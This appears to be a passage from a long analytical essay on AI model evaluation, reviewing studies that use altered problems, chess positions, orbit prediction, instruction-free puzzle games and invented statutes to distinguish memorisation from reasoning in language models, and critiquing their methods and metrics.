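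More reasoning did not remove the gap. When GPT-OSS-20B went from low to medium reasoning effort, its accuracy rose from 90.8% to 94.3% on the real articles and from 87.7% to 89.9% on the fictitious ones. At high effort, both scores fell slightly.

The task probably explains much of the contrast with the riddles. The articles contain the facts the model needs, and the instructions rule out other sources. A riddle has no such text to consult, and its familiar wording strongly cues the well-known answer.

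### Rewritten software tests

In *RepoReasoner*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered problems taken from real software. Programmers write tests that run a piece of code and compare the result with an expected value. The researchers hid the expected value and asked seven models to predict it from the source files. In one case, a climate program builds a grid with 90 steps of latitude and 180 of longitude, and the expected dimensions are (90, 180, 1). Changing 90 to 60 would make the answer (60, 180, 1), but a model that had memorised the test might still give 90.

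Wang and colleagues had an AI tool change the inputs and run each new test to find the correct output. When the prompt contained the files the test used, every model scored lower on the rewritten tests, by 3.0 to 8.8 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1, the best of them, fell from 69.1% to 65.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on memorisation.

Their evidence for this is weak, because the new tests were probably harder. The tool was asked to design "a more complex test case", and it considered edge cases and different types of data. Another of their experiments counts against memorisation. A model that remembers the expected value doesn't need the files, so memory should have helped at least as much when some were missing. But when a search program selected the files, and could miss some that mattered, the gap shrank to 2.5 points or less for every model, and one model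 did slightly better on the rewritten tests.

They sorted the wrong answers into formatting errors, confused identifiers and wrong values, but didn't report how many of the wrong values were the old values from the original tests. They could have learned more by including that count.

### Removing the correct option

A simpler alteration for multiple-choice questions is to replace the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) introduced this as a general way to distinguish reasoning from memorisation, and *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to medicine.

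Bedi and colleagues altered 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, by replacing the correct option with a new one. A clinician checked them, and the final test used the 68 for which the new option was correct. The check is necessary because another option may become acceptable once the best one is removed. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about an unborn animal that already has the basic structure of its kind. The correct answer is "a fetus", but without that option, "an embryo" is close enough to make the question ambiguous.

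All six models did worse on the altered medical questions:

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should score the same on both versions, because both require the same clinical reasoning. A lower score on the altered version would suggest that the model relies on patterns from its training text.

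A model could pass this test, which replaces the correct option with "None of the other answers", from memory. If it recalls from a textbook that the right response to a patient is reassurance, and doesn't find "Reassurance" among the options, it will choose "None of the other answers". A model that worked out the treatment from the symptoms would do the same. A model that fails picks one of the original wrong options. No textbook gives that option as the answer, so the error doesn't fit the definition of a retrieval failure.

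The test may mostly measure how willing a model is to reject every option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues tried it on MMLU, which is public, and on a Spanish university entrance exam that had never been public. Accuracy fell by an average of 57% of its original value on MMLU and 50% on the private exam. The difference may reflect contamination, but accuracy fell nearly as much on the private exam, where contamination was unlikely. Some models also did far worse than chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 9% of the altered English MMLU questions right, when random guessing among four options would give 25%, so it was avoiding the new option.

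Tam and colleagues separated the two effects by also using "None of the above" as a wrong option. Across 28 models, adding it as a wrong option made little difference, while making it the correct one reduced accuracy by 30% to 50%. The drop was smaller for mathematics questions than for most others, probably because a model can calculate the answer first and then find that it is not listed. They then trained a small Llama model on questions with this option. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when the option was correct but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong, because the model had become more likely to choose it in both cases.

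Models differ greatly in how readily they choose "None of the above". In *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026), models that answered questions about videos rarely chose it, wherever it appeared in the list. But some image models in *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025) chose it so readily that they scored 19 to 37 points higher when it was correct than when another option was. An evaluator who uses this alteration should include both questions where "None of the above" is correct and questions where another option is.

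Bedi and colleagues tested models in March and April 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The two models they classed as reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy, which is some reason to expect smaller losses from newer models. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) still listed the substitution test as future work.

### Could the altered problems simply be harder?

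Altered problems can be harder for reasons unrelated to memory. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that addition in base 11 involves an extra digit and that sums in base 9 are longer on average. They used bases on both sides of ten to limit the effect of these differences. Their music task is harder to defend, because musicians often find a note of a melody in an unfamiliar key by recalling the note in the usual key and then shifting it, which adds a step.

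Evaluators can avoid the objection that an altered problem may simply be harder by choosing changes that make it easier, such as removing the trick from a riddle. The 100 adults found the riddles much easier without the trick, but the models did worse on them, so general difficulty is not a good explanation for the models' errors.

If a model answers the base-9 sum with 82, the predicted wrong answer, far more often than with 81 or 84, it is probably adding in base 10. Counting the predicted wrong answers is therefore more informative than measuring the fall in accuracy, so the low counts in MemoReason matter.

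### Could the model assume a typing error?

A model may notice the change and take it for a mistake. Someone who knows the riddle about the fathers and sons could easily think "four fish" was a slip for "three fish". A model that does the same answers the question it assumes the user meant to ask.

The wording of some altered riddles may make a reader suspect a mistake in the question. One describes a boat full of people with more than one person on board and asks how that is possible, though there is nothing to explain. However, the human participants read the same words and usually gave the literal answer.

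An evaluator can test whether a model assumed the change was a mistake by adding a sentence that says the change is deliberate. If the failures disappear, the model could solve the altered problem and had probably been changing it back to the familiar one. The added sentence is also a hint not to trust a remembered answer, so the evaluator should report results with and without it. Fascendini and colleagues gave no such warning, so their results can't show how often the models assumed a mistake.

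MemoReason leaves less room for this because it instructs models to use only the document. In the question about Velanthor, OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote that the year 1949 might be a typo, but it accepted the year and correctly answered 11. This single example shows only that a model can suspect an error and still follow the text.

If the model says it has assumed that "four fish" means three, the user can correct it. If it makes that assumption without saying so and just explains the three generations, the user gets a wrong answer and no sign that the model answered a different question.

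### Don't people answer from habit too?

People also have habits that lower their scores on these tests. Tam and colleagues cite a study in which students' average score fell from 0.614 to 0.418 when "None of the above" was the correct answer. In the riddle study, people's tendency to take questions literally accounted for 57.6% of their errors on the original riddles.

It is also reasonable to expect a trick in something that looks like a riddle, since most riddles have one. Fascendini and colleagues reply that the models still failed to check whether the question needed a trick. This is a fair answer, because the altered text contains enough information to show that no trick is needed.

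Their comparison with people is weaker than it looks, though. They excluded eight trials in which the participant already knew the riddle. In the remaining trials, people had no stored solution to misapply, while most of the riddles had probably appeared many times in the models' training data. A fairer experiment would teach people the 30 original solutions and test them on the altered versions weeks later. Wu and colleagues suggest that people can adapt to unfamiliar rules given enough time, but didn't test this.

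If people who knew the riddles made the same mistakes, we should be cautious about what the models' wrong answers imply. A person who answers "three generations" out of habit can usually count to four when somebody points out the extra fish, and a model that fails an altered problem on its first attempt may also be able to derive the answer.

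## Testing in domains whose rules are fully known: chess, planetary orbits and invented games

If we can write down all the rules of a domain, a program can generate thousands of test cases and mark every answer, whereas altering a famous riddle by hand produces one case at a time. The program can also generate cases that, like the randomly filled table of products, are almost certainly missing from any training text. Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that chess has about 10⁴³ possible positions, far more than any training text could hold.

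Exact rules don't remove the other difficulty with altered problems, which is that an unfamiliar case may also be a harder one.

### Three sets of chess positions

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested five language models on three sets of 500 positions:

- **Openings** occur at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players. Books and websites discuss them at length, so a model can probably recall a good move.
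- **Random play** starts from the normal starting position and continues with ten random legal moves by each side. None of these positions is in the database, but they still look like the early part of a game.
- **Scattered pieces** have the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. Many of these positions could never arise in a real game.

Each prompt gave a position in a standard line of text. The instructions were to name the best move, give a reason of no more than three sentences, and not use web searches or other tools.

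The researchers scored each move by its centipawn loss, where 100 centipawns are worth one pawn. The chess engine Stockfish rates the position from the player's side before and after the move, and the loss is the drop in the rating:

loss = rating before − rating after

The loss cannot go below 0 or above 1,000. A loss under 10 means the move was about as good as the engine's own choice, and a loss well over 100 means it was a blunder. An illegal move scores 1,000, the same as being checkmated.

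In one scattered position, White is in check, and moving the king to b6 leaves White ahead by 324 centipawns. GPT-5 took a piece with its knight instead. The move was legal but let Black stop White's pawn from becoming a queen, and White's evaluation fell by 992 centipawns to −668. GPT-3.5 tried to turn the pawn into a queen immediately, which is illegal because it leaves White in check.

The table gives the average loss for each set, with the share of illegal moves in brackets. The last column is the generalization ratio, the average loss on scattered pieces divided by the average loss on openings.

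| Model | Openings | Random play | Scattered pieces | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 648 (62.8%) | 893 (82.4%) | 989 (95.8%) | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 175 (14.4%) | 514 (28.0%) | 849 (67.6%) | 4.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 56 (3.0%) | 441 (21.0%) | 838 (65.0%) | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking off | 35 (2.2%) | 434 (17.0%) | 830 (72.0%) | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal thinking | 14 (0.2%) | 207 (8.2%) | 729 (51.6%) | 52 |
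| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9 (0%) | 70 (0%) | 287 (12.4%) | 31 |

Every model did worse as the positions became less familiar. Each model gave its move in two notations, but the GPT rows show results for a different notation than the Claude and Gemini rows, so small differences between companies mean little.

Losses and rates of illegal moves are a better guide to generalization than the ratio used by Pleiss and colleagues, who treat a value close to 1 as a sign of strong generalization. GPT-3.5 is the worst player in the table but has the best ratio, 1.5, because it also played the openings terribly. The researchers do say that the ratio is meaningful only for a model that beats random play on familiar positions, which rules out GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. But the ratio is also misleading for GPT-5, which played better in all three sets when it reasoned more. Its ratio still rose from 15 to 31,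 because the denominator had fallen almost to zero.

### Illegal moves

Chess's rules for legal moves are the same in every position, so a player who applies them should break them no more often in an unfamiliar position. Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that learned by playing against itself, made no illegal moves in any set. At their lowest reasoning settings, all five language models proposed illegal moves in more than half of the scattered positions. Pleiss and colleagues regard this as their most robust evidence that models fail to apply the rules outside familiar positions.

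These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because it is also easier to break the rules in the scattered positions. The player to move is in check in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of the openings and 3.4% of the random-play positions. A player in check must move the king, block the attack or capture the attacking piece, so most otherwise legal moves are illegal. Depending on the model, 57% to 97% of the illegal moves in scattered positions occur when the player is in check.

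The rate of illegal moves still rises when we count only positions where the player is not in check. GPT-4o made illegal moves in 32.7% of these random-play positions and 51.7% of the scattered ones. The other models show the same pattern, with smaller gaps than in the full sets. Familiarity explains this remaining rise better than it explains the rest of the result, though the scattered positions also differ from the others in their pawns and open lines.

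The researchers limited Claude's answers to 1,024 tokens, and 200 of its 500 answers on scattered pieces reached the limit. Those 200 began with written reasoning, although the prompt did not allow any before the move, and they counted as illegal if they ended without a legal move. Claude's illegal-move rate was 72% across all 500 answers and 54.3% among the 300 that stayed under the limit. Claude may have run out of tokens on the hardest positions, so neither figure is a good estimate of how it would do with a higher limit.

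An illegal move is also not necessarily a retrieval failure. To show that it was, the researchers would have had to find that the move is common in similar familiar positions, and they did not count such moves. GPT-3.5's attempt to make a queen looks like a retrieval failure, since promoting a pawn to a queen is nearly always right when it is legal. Other illegal moves, such as GPT-4o's attempt in the same position to move a piece from b7 to g7, look more like a failure to keep track of the board.

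### Are the unfamiliar positions harder to play well?

The quality of the legal moves is harder to interpret because the sets differ in difficulty. Even Leela's average loss varied from 4 to 54 centipawns between them. Pleiss and colleagues allowed for this by comparing each model with a player who chooses legal moves at random. On openings, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost an average of 26 centipawns when its move was legal, about a quarter of the random player's loss. On scattered pieces, none of the GPT models did better than the random player at the lowest reasoning setting.

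The study did not compare the models with human players. Strong players recognise familiar groups of pieces, and these are mostly missing from a random board, so people would probably choose weaker moves there too. But the researchers expect that people would still follow the rules. They cite an experiment in which experts and novices looked for checks on a board that showed letters instead of the usual symbols. The players were slower but made errors less than 1% of the time. That task is simpler than finding a good legal move among twenty scattered pieces.

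### What extra reasoning changed

The comparison between companies used the lowest reasoning settings, so, like the riddle experiment, it shows what the models do when they answer quickly. Only GPT-5 was also tested with more reasoning. At moderate effort, its rate of illegal moves fell from 65% to 12.4% on scattered pieces and from 21% to zero on random play. Almost all of the remaining illegal moves came when it was in check. In scattered positions where it was not in check, only about 1% of its moves were illegal.

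GPT-5 had almost certainly never seen the random-play positions, yet all 500 moves it proposed were legal, with an average loss of 70. This is good evidence that it derived the moves rather than recalled them.

Pleiss and colleagues conclude instead that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorization. They divided the percentage reduction in loss from reasoning by the number of tokens the model used. The reduction averaged 22.5% per 1,000 tokens on openings, 7.2% on random play and 3.8% on scattered pieces. But GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens per opening and 11,800 per random-play position. A loss cannot fall by more than 100%, so even perfect play on the random-play set would have given only 100 ÷ 11.8 ≈ 8.5% per 1,000 tokens. The measure mostly reflects that the model worked longer on unfamiliar positions, as a person would.

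They also report that progress between generations has slowed most on unfamiliar positions. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the loss fell by 70% on openings but by only 6% on scattered pieces. The minimal setting disables most of GPT-5's ability to reason before answering. With moderate reasoning, its loss on scattered pieces was 66% lower than GPT-4o's.

### A model that predicted orbits

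A chess move can be right or wrong under the known rules, but a right answer doesn't show which rule produced it. Planetary orbits are a good place to study this, because two very different descriptions of them give nearly the same predictions. Johannes Kepler found in the seventeenth century that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity:

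F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Newton's law of gravitation is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. Kepler's ellipses predict where a planet will be, but they don't give the force on it.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model trained only to predict orbits would learn Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. Its training data contained no text about physics.

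The model predicted orbits in solar systems it had not seen with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean the predictions accounted for all the variation in the true values. It had not memorised these orbits, so it must have learned some general way of continuing them.

To test whether the model had learned Newton's law, the researchers trained it further on true forces and then examined the forces it predicted for other points. They ran symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of 1,000 predictions each. The search found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When a simple program with access to the true masses, positions and velocities made the predictions, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

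Vafa and colleagues write that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all the samples came from the same trained model, so the five formulas are better understood as five poor fits. If the model's predictions follow no simple formula, a search will return a different one whenever the sample changes. The result does show that the model had not learned to use Newton's law.

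### The inductive bias probe

The force test examines one quantity. Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, which they call an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some rules over others when the data fit many of them. A model that has learned how a domain works should extend a few examples in ways that respect that structure. The probe has five steps:

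1. Choose the true rules of the domain and use them to work out the state behind each input. In chess, the input could be a list of moves and the state would be the position on the board.
2. Invent a small data set that gives each state a random label, 0 or 1. Inputs with the same state always get the same label.
3. Train a fresh copy of the model on that data set.
4. Ask the copy to label inputs it was not trained on.
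5. Repeat with many data sets, and record how often the copies give the same label to each pair of inputs.

The respecting-state measure is the share of same-state pairs that get the same label, and the distinguishing-state measure is the share of different-state pairs that get different labels.

One of the researchers' own domains is simple enough to work through by hand. A walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions, and each letter moves it one step right (R) or left (L). The inputs R and RLR end at position 2, while RR and RRRL end at position 3. We can test two models on four data sets, one for each way of labelling these two positions. One model tracks the position, and the other uses only the last letter.

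| Labels for positions 2 and 3 | Tracks the position: R, RLR, RR, RRRL | Looks at the last letter: R, RLR, RR, RRRL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Respecting state | 8 of 8 pairs = 1 | 6 of 8 pairs = 0.75 |
| Distinguishing state | 8 of 16 pairs = 0.5 | 4 of 16 pairs = 0.25 |

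Each data set has two same-state pairs and four different-state pairs, for a total of 8 same-state and 16 different-state pairs across all the data sets. The model that looks at the last letter treats RR like R, though they end in different places, and treats RR differently from RRRL, though they end in the same place. The model that tracks the position gets only 0.5 for distinguishing state because two positions with random labels will match half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the measures so that 1 is perfect on both. They need both measures because a model that gives every input the same label would score perfectly on respecting state without distinguishing any states.

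An orbit's state is continuous and consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, so the researchers used numbers instead of labels. They compared the copies with a program that had the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar ones.

The same gap appears in the board game Othello. After training on 20 million games, a transformer's top choice was a legal move 99.9% of the time, yet it scored only 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing state. When the researchers trained models to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often had errors but frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The models had learned little about the board beyond what they needed to find legal moves. A high rate of legal moves in familiar games is therefore weak evidence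 that a model keeps track of the whole board, which is one reason the scattered chess positions are useful.

### General language models and unlabelled forces

An orbit model trained without physics texts has to infer Newton's law from its data, whereas a general language model has seen the law many times in training. In an appendix, Vafa and colleagues tested three general models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not retrain these models, so they did not run the probe. Instead, they gave each model 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with a number called the "outcome" for ten of them, and asked for the rest. The outcomes were the sizes of the gravitational force, but the prompt didn't say so. Most of the predictions across five solar systems were poor.

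The task is easy for someone who guesses that the outcomes are gravitational forces. The masses stay the same within one solar system, so the force multiplied by r² should be constant. In the example prompt, the outcome is about 0.00002908 when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). There r² = 26.06² + 7.01² ≈ 728.3, so the product is about 0.0212. The next known outcome gives about the same product. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), r² is about 656.5, so the missing outcome is 0.0212 ÷ 656.5 ≈ 0.0000323.

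The poor predictions show that these models did not recognise a familiar law in unlabelled numbers, or did not carry out hundreds of small calculations with it. They might still have been able to apply the law if the prompt had named it, since finding a rule and using one are separate abilities, as with Gao and Bi's planted theorems. All three models are also well over a year old.

### The reply: better coordinates and a shorter memory

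*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit model failed to learn Newton's law because of how its designers set it up. Liu and colleagues changed three things about that setup.

Liu and colleagues first examined the coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and treated every bin as a separate token. Each token started training with its own random list of numbers, which did not indicate that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues checked the trained model with a linear probe, which finds the weighted sum of a model's internal numbers that best matches a known quantity. For the true coordinates, the match had an R² of only 0.86. A model with such imprecise coordinates cannot calculate distances accurately, and Newton's law of gravitation depends on distance. Liu and colleagues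 replaced the bins with continuous coordinates.

Continuous coordinates caused a new problem. When the model predicts a long path, it uses its own earlier predictions as input, so small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Adding a little random noise to the past positions during training made the model much more robust to such errors.

They then shortened the context, which is the number of past positions the model can see. Newton's laws need only two. If the time step Δt is small,

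next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, in units where the acceleration due to gravity is 1 ÷ r², and the time step Δt is 0.2. The planet was at (0.980, −0.199) one step ago and is now at (1, 0). The acceleration points towards the sun, so it is (−1, 0), and multiplying by Δt² gives (−0.04, 0). The next position is (2 − 0.980 − 0.04, 0.199) = (0.980, 0.199), which matches the true circle to three decimal places. A model given only two positions has everything in this formula except the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

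In a model with a context of two positions, a linear probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. In a model with a context of 100, the R² for force fell to about 0.9, but a probe recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. The long-context model had learned Kepler's description of the orbit as an ellipse, and it also predicted positions more accurately.

### What remains of the original conclusion

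In the reply, the model that relied on ellipses made the best predictions. This supports Vafa and colleagues' main point that accurate predictions don't show that a model has learned the underlying law.

With a better way of reading coordinates, the long-context transformer trained on orbits learned a single, coherent description, the ellipse, that is true of every orbit in the data. This undermines the idea that transformers trained on orbits end up with a jumble of rules of thumb. Ellipses follow from Newton's law, so the model was applying a real regularity to new planets. It didn't learn the law itself because ellipses were enough for its task.

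But Liu and colleagues helped the model to find that rule. They chose a context of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equations. They also gave every simulated sun the same pull, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. The model therefore never had to learn how the force changes with mass, which is part of Newton's law and which the original experiment required it to learn.

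The two groups also used different probes. A linear probe can show that a quantity is present in a model's internal numbers, but not that the model would use it in a new task, which the inductive bias probe tests directly. Running the inductive bias probe on the short-context model would show whether that model can apply what it has learned about forces to new questions.

### Games with no instructions

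ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can find the rules of a domain by acting in it. Its turn-based puzzle games come without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* how it set a human standard. It tried the games on about 500 members of the public, who had not been selected for skill at puzzles, and people could solve all of them. For each level, the standard is the median number of actions among those who finished it. A model that finds a solution by trying everything will use far more actions.

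When the test came out in March 2026, frontier models scored below 1%, and Pleiss and colleagues cite this as evidence of persistent limits. The scores then rose very quickly:

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Frontier models at launch | below 1% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
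| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The July score comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, gave the November scores for the standard setup in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The higher November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't label the setup, but Faisal (2026) confirms in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the special setup to reach 100%. Claude probably needed it to reach 97.7% too.

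In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup, called the provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. Neither setup tells the model the rules. The gap between the two columns therefore reflects how well a model retains what it discovers during a game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model had passed the first level on the official setup. With both memory features on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

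The models' notes are some of the best evidence about how they solve the games. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra recorded game mechanics as logical rules and invented a compact notation to track objects and plans. One entry gave the turn number, the player's coordinates, what the player was carrying and which way it was facing. In a separate experiment where it could run code, Astra wrote separate programs for a maze game with guards to find routes, handle combat and compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels.

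Smaller systems can do this too. The agent in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) used a compressed open-weight model and ran on a single graphics card without internet access. It tested its guesses about a game with short batches of actions and kept files of confirmed and rejected rules. Its weights were not trained on the test games. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard.

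These results are strong evidence that models can work out unfamiliar rules and then derive moves from them. Training on text about many mazes and guards still helps a model choose what to try, but it has to find out which of those ideas hold in the game it is playing. The low number of actions suggests that little of its success came from guessing.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepts that the model builds symbolic models of its surroundings, which he has long argued AI needs. He says the key question is how robust this ability is. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems. Like the planted theorems, the games also have no famous answers that could mislead a model.

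## Testing frameworks stated in prose, where commentary can stand in for the premises

Philosophy, law and social theory have many famous answers that could mislead a model, and a program usually can't mark answers in these fields. A framework there starts with a founding text, such as a book or a statute, and the commentary on it becomes much longer than the text itself. John Rawls, for example, set out his theory of justice in a single book in 1971, and philosophers have been summarising, defending and attacking it ever since. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) points out that the weights of every current language model encode philosophy's secondary texts as well as its primary ones, along with popular articles and informal commentary.

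A secondary account is a summary, commentary or textbook version of a framework. Most are accurate about the main claims, but they simplify and concentrate on a few well-known cases. To detect a model that relies on one, the evaluator needs cases where the account and the premises lead to different answers.

### Separating the name from the premises

A framework's name brings its commentary with it. The evaluator can separate the two by asking the same question under three conditions:

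1. **Name only.** The prompt names the framework and doesn't explain it.
2. **Premises only.** The prompt states the premises in full, without the name or any vocabulary that would give it away.
3. **Changed premise.** The prompt names the framework but says that one premise is different, and states the new one.

A model that derives its answer follows the premises in every condition, while one that retrieves gives the answer associated with the framework's name. The changed premise serves the same purpose as the changed fact in an altered problem. As with formal frameworks, the evaluator works out every answer beforehand, but for prose frameworks two people need to derive each answer independently.

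If a model answers correctly when given only the premises but incorrectly when given only the framework's name, it can do the derivation, and the name probably led it to a stored answer. If the results are reversed, the correct answer probably came from memory. The premises-only condition fails if the model can identify the framework from the wording. For example, the phrase "veil of ignorance" identifies the framework as Rawls's. After the model has answered, the evaluator should ask whether it can identify the source of the premises.

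### Rawls's difference principle

Rawls's difference principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Suppose a society can give its three groups shares of either (10, 10, 10) or (11, 50, 1000). The slogan "Rawls favours equality" suggests (10, 10, 10). The principle requires comparing the smallest shares, 10 and 11, and choosing (11, 50, 1000), even though the richest group gets about 91 times as much as the poorest.

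This example simplifies Rawls in several ways, and the prompt has to say so:

- One number stands for everything Rawls counts as a share, which includes powers, opportunities and the social bases of self-respect as well as money.
- Both arrangements protect equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, which take priority over the difference principle.
- The richest group can't use its wealth to buy political influence.
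- No other arrangement is possible. If (12, 20, 30) were available, the principle would prefer it.

Without these statements, a model could choose (10, 10, 10) because a share of 1,000 would let one group dominate politics. An evaluator would be wrong to mark this as a retrieval failure, because the answer can reasonably be derived from Rawls's other premises.

Changing the premise should change the answer. If the prompt says that Rawls wanted the largest total, the right choice between these two arrangements is still (11, 50, 1000), so a model that ignored the change would go unnoticed. A third arrangement, (5, 900, 1000), solves this:

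| Rule | (10, 10, 10) | (11, 50, 1000) | (5, 900, 1000) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference principle: largest smallest share | 10 | 11 | 5 | (11, 50, 1000) |
| Changed premise: largest total | 30 | 1,061 | 1,905 | (5, 900, 1000) |
| Slogan: smallest gap between top and bottom | 0 | 989 | 995 | (10, 10, 10) |

With the changed premise, each answer shows what the model relied on. A model that uses the new premise picks (5, 900, 1000), one that recalls Rawls's real principle picks (11, 50, 1000), and one that recalls the slogan picks (10, 10, 10). A change doesn't help if recall also leads to the right answer. For example, if the new premise were that no group may have more than ten times the share of another, the right answer would be (10, 10, 10), which a model that recalls the slogan would also pick.

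A model's answer might also include the objection that Rawls would never have accepted the new premise, since he spent much of his book arguing against maximising the total. The tester should therefore ask what follows from the premise, not what Rawls would say.

Current models would probably pass the name-only version of this question, because good textbooks explain that Rawls allows inequalities that help the worst-off. The version with a changed premise is the harder test. No published study seems to have run all three conditions on a philosophical framework, so the best evidence comes from related work, mostly in law.

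### A sleep mask for Newcomb's problem

Decision theory has similar questions with more surprising answers. In Newcomb's problem, a demon that predicts people's choices very well offers a player two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if the demon predicted the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Taking only the second box is strong evidence that it contains the million, so the usual summary is that evidential decision theorists take one box.

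*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) includes a question about a variant with transparent boxes. Alice can buy a sleep mask before she plays. Should she buy the mask and wear it?

Suppose Alice follows evidential decision theory. The demon knows whether she will wear the mask, and if she won't, it fills the big box only if it predicts that she will take that box alone after seeing the money. If Alice could see $1 million in the box, her choice would give her no further evidence about its contents, so she would take both boxes. The demon foresees this and leaves the big box empty, so she gets $1,000. With the mask on, she faces the original problem, takes one box and gets $1 million. The mask is therefore worth buying at any price below $999,000.

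The usual summary, that evidential decision theorists always take one box, gives the opposite answer, because Alice then wouldn't need a mask. The right answer also changes if the premise is changed to causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about. A follower of that theory takes both boxes with or without the mask, gets $1,000 either way and shouldn't pay for the mask.

The question may not be new to a model, because philosophers have long discussed agents who would pay to avoid information. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* also uses models' answers to measure how similar two models are, not whether the answers are correct. But it separates questions about capability from questions about attitudes, such as whether to cooperate with an exact copy of oneself. Only capability questions can expose a retrieval failure, because the premises of an attitude question don't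 determine its answer.

### Invented statutes

Tax law is an exception among prose frameworks because some statutes are precise enough for a program to apply. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) explains that statutes make good tests because a legislature could have written a tax rule differently, and the prompt can supply whichever version the evaluator wants. Mathematics problems, by contrast, rely on universal rules of arithmetic that models learn in training. The SARA test set contains nine sections of the US tax code, edited to remove ambiguity, and 376 cases that ask about a person's taxes.

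Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, went further and invented statutes that nobody could have written commentary on. In one, section 1001(a) defines a "rolang" as any soultratessly or any parkinse. Section 1001(b) defines a soultratessly as any oxideney or chastiles, and section 1001(c) defines a parkinse as any portle or frestes. Alexis is a portle, so section 1001(c) applies to her and section 1001(b) doesn't. GPT-3 restated all three definitions almost perfectly but then concluded that section 1001(b) applied.

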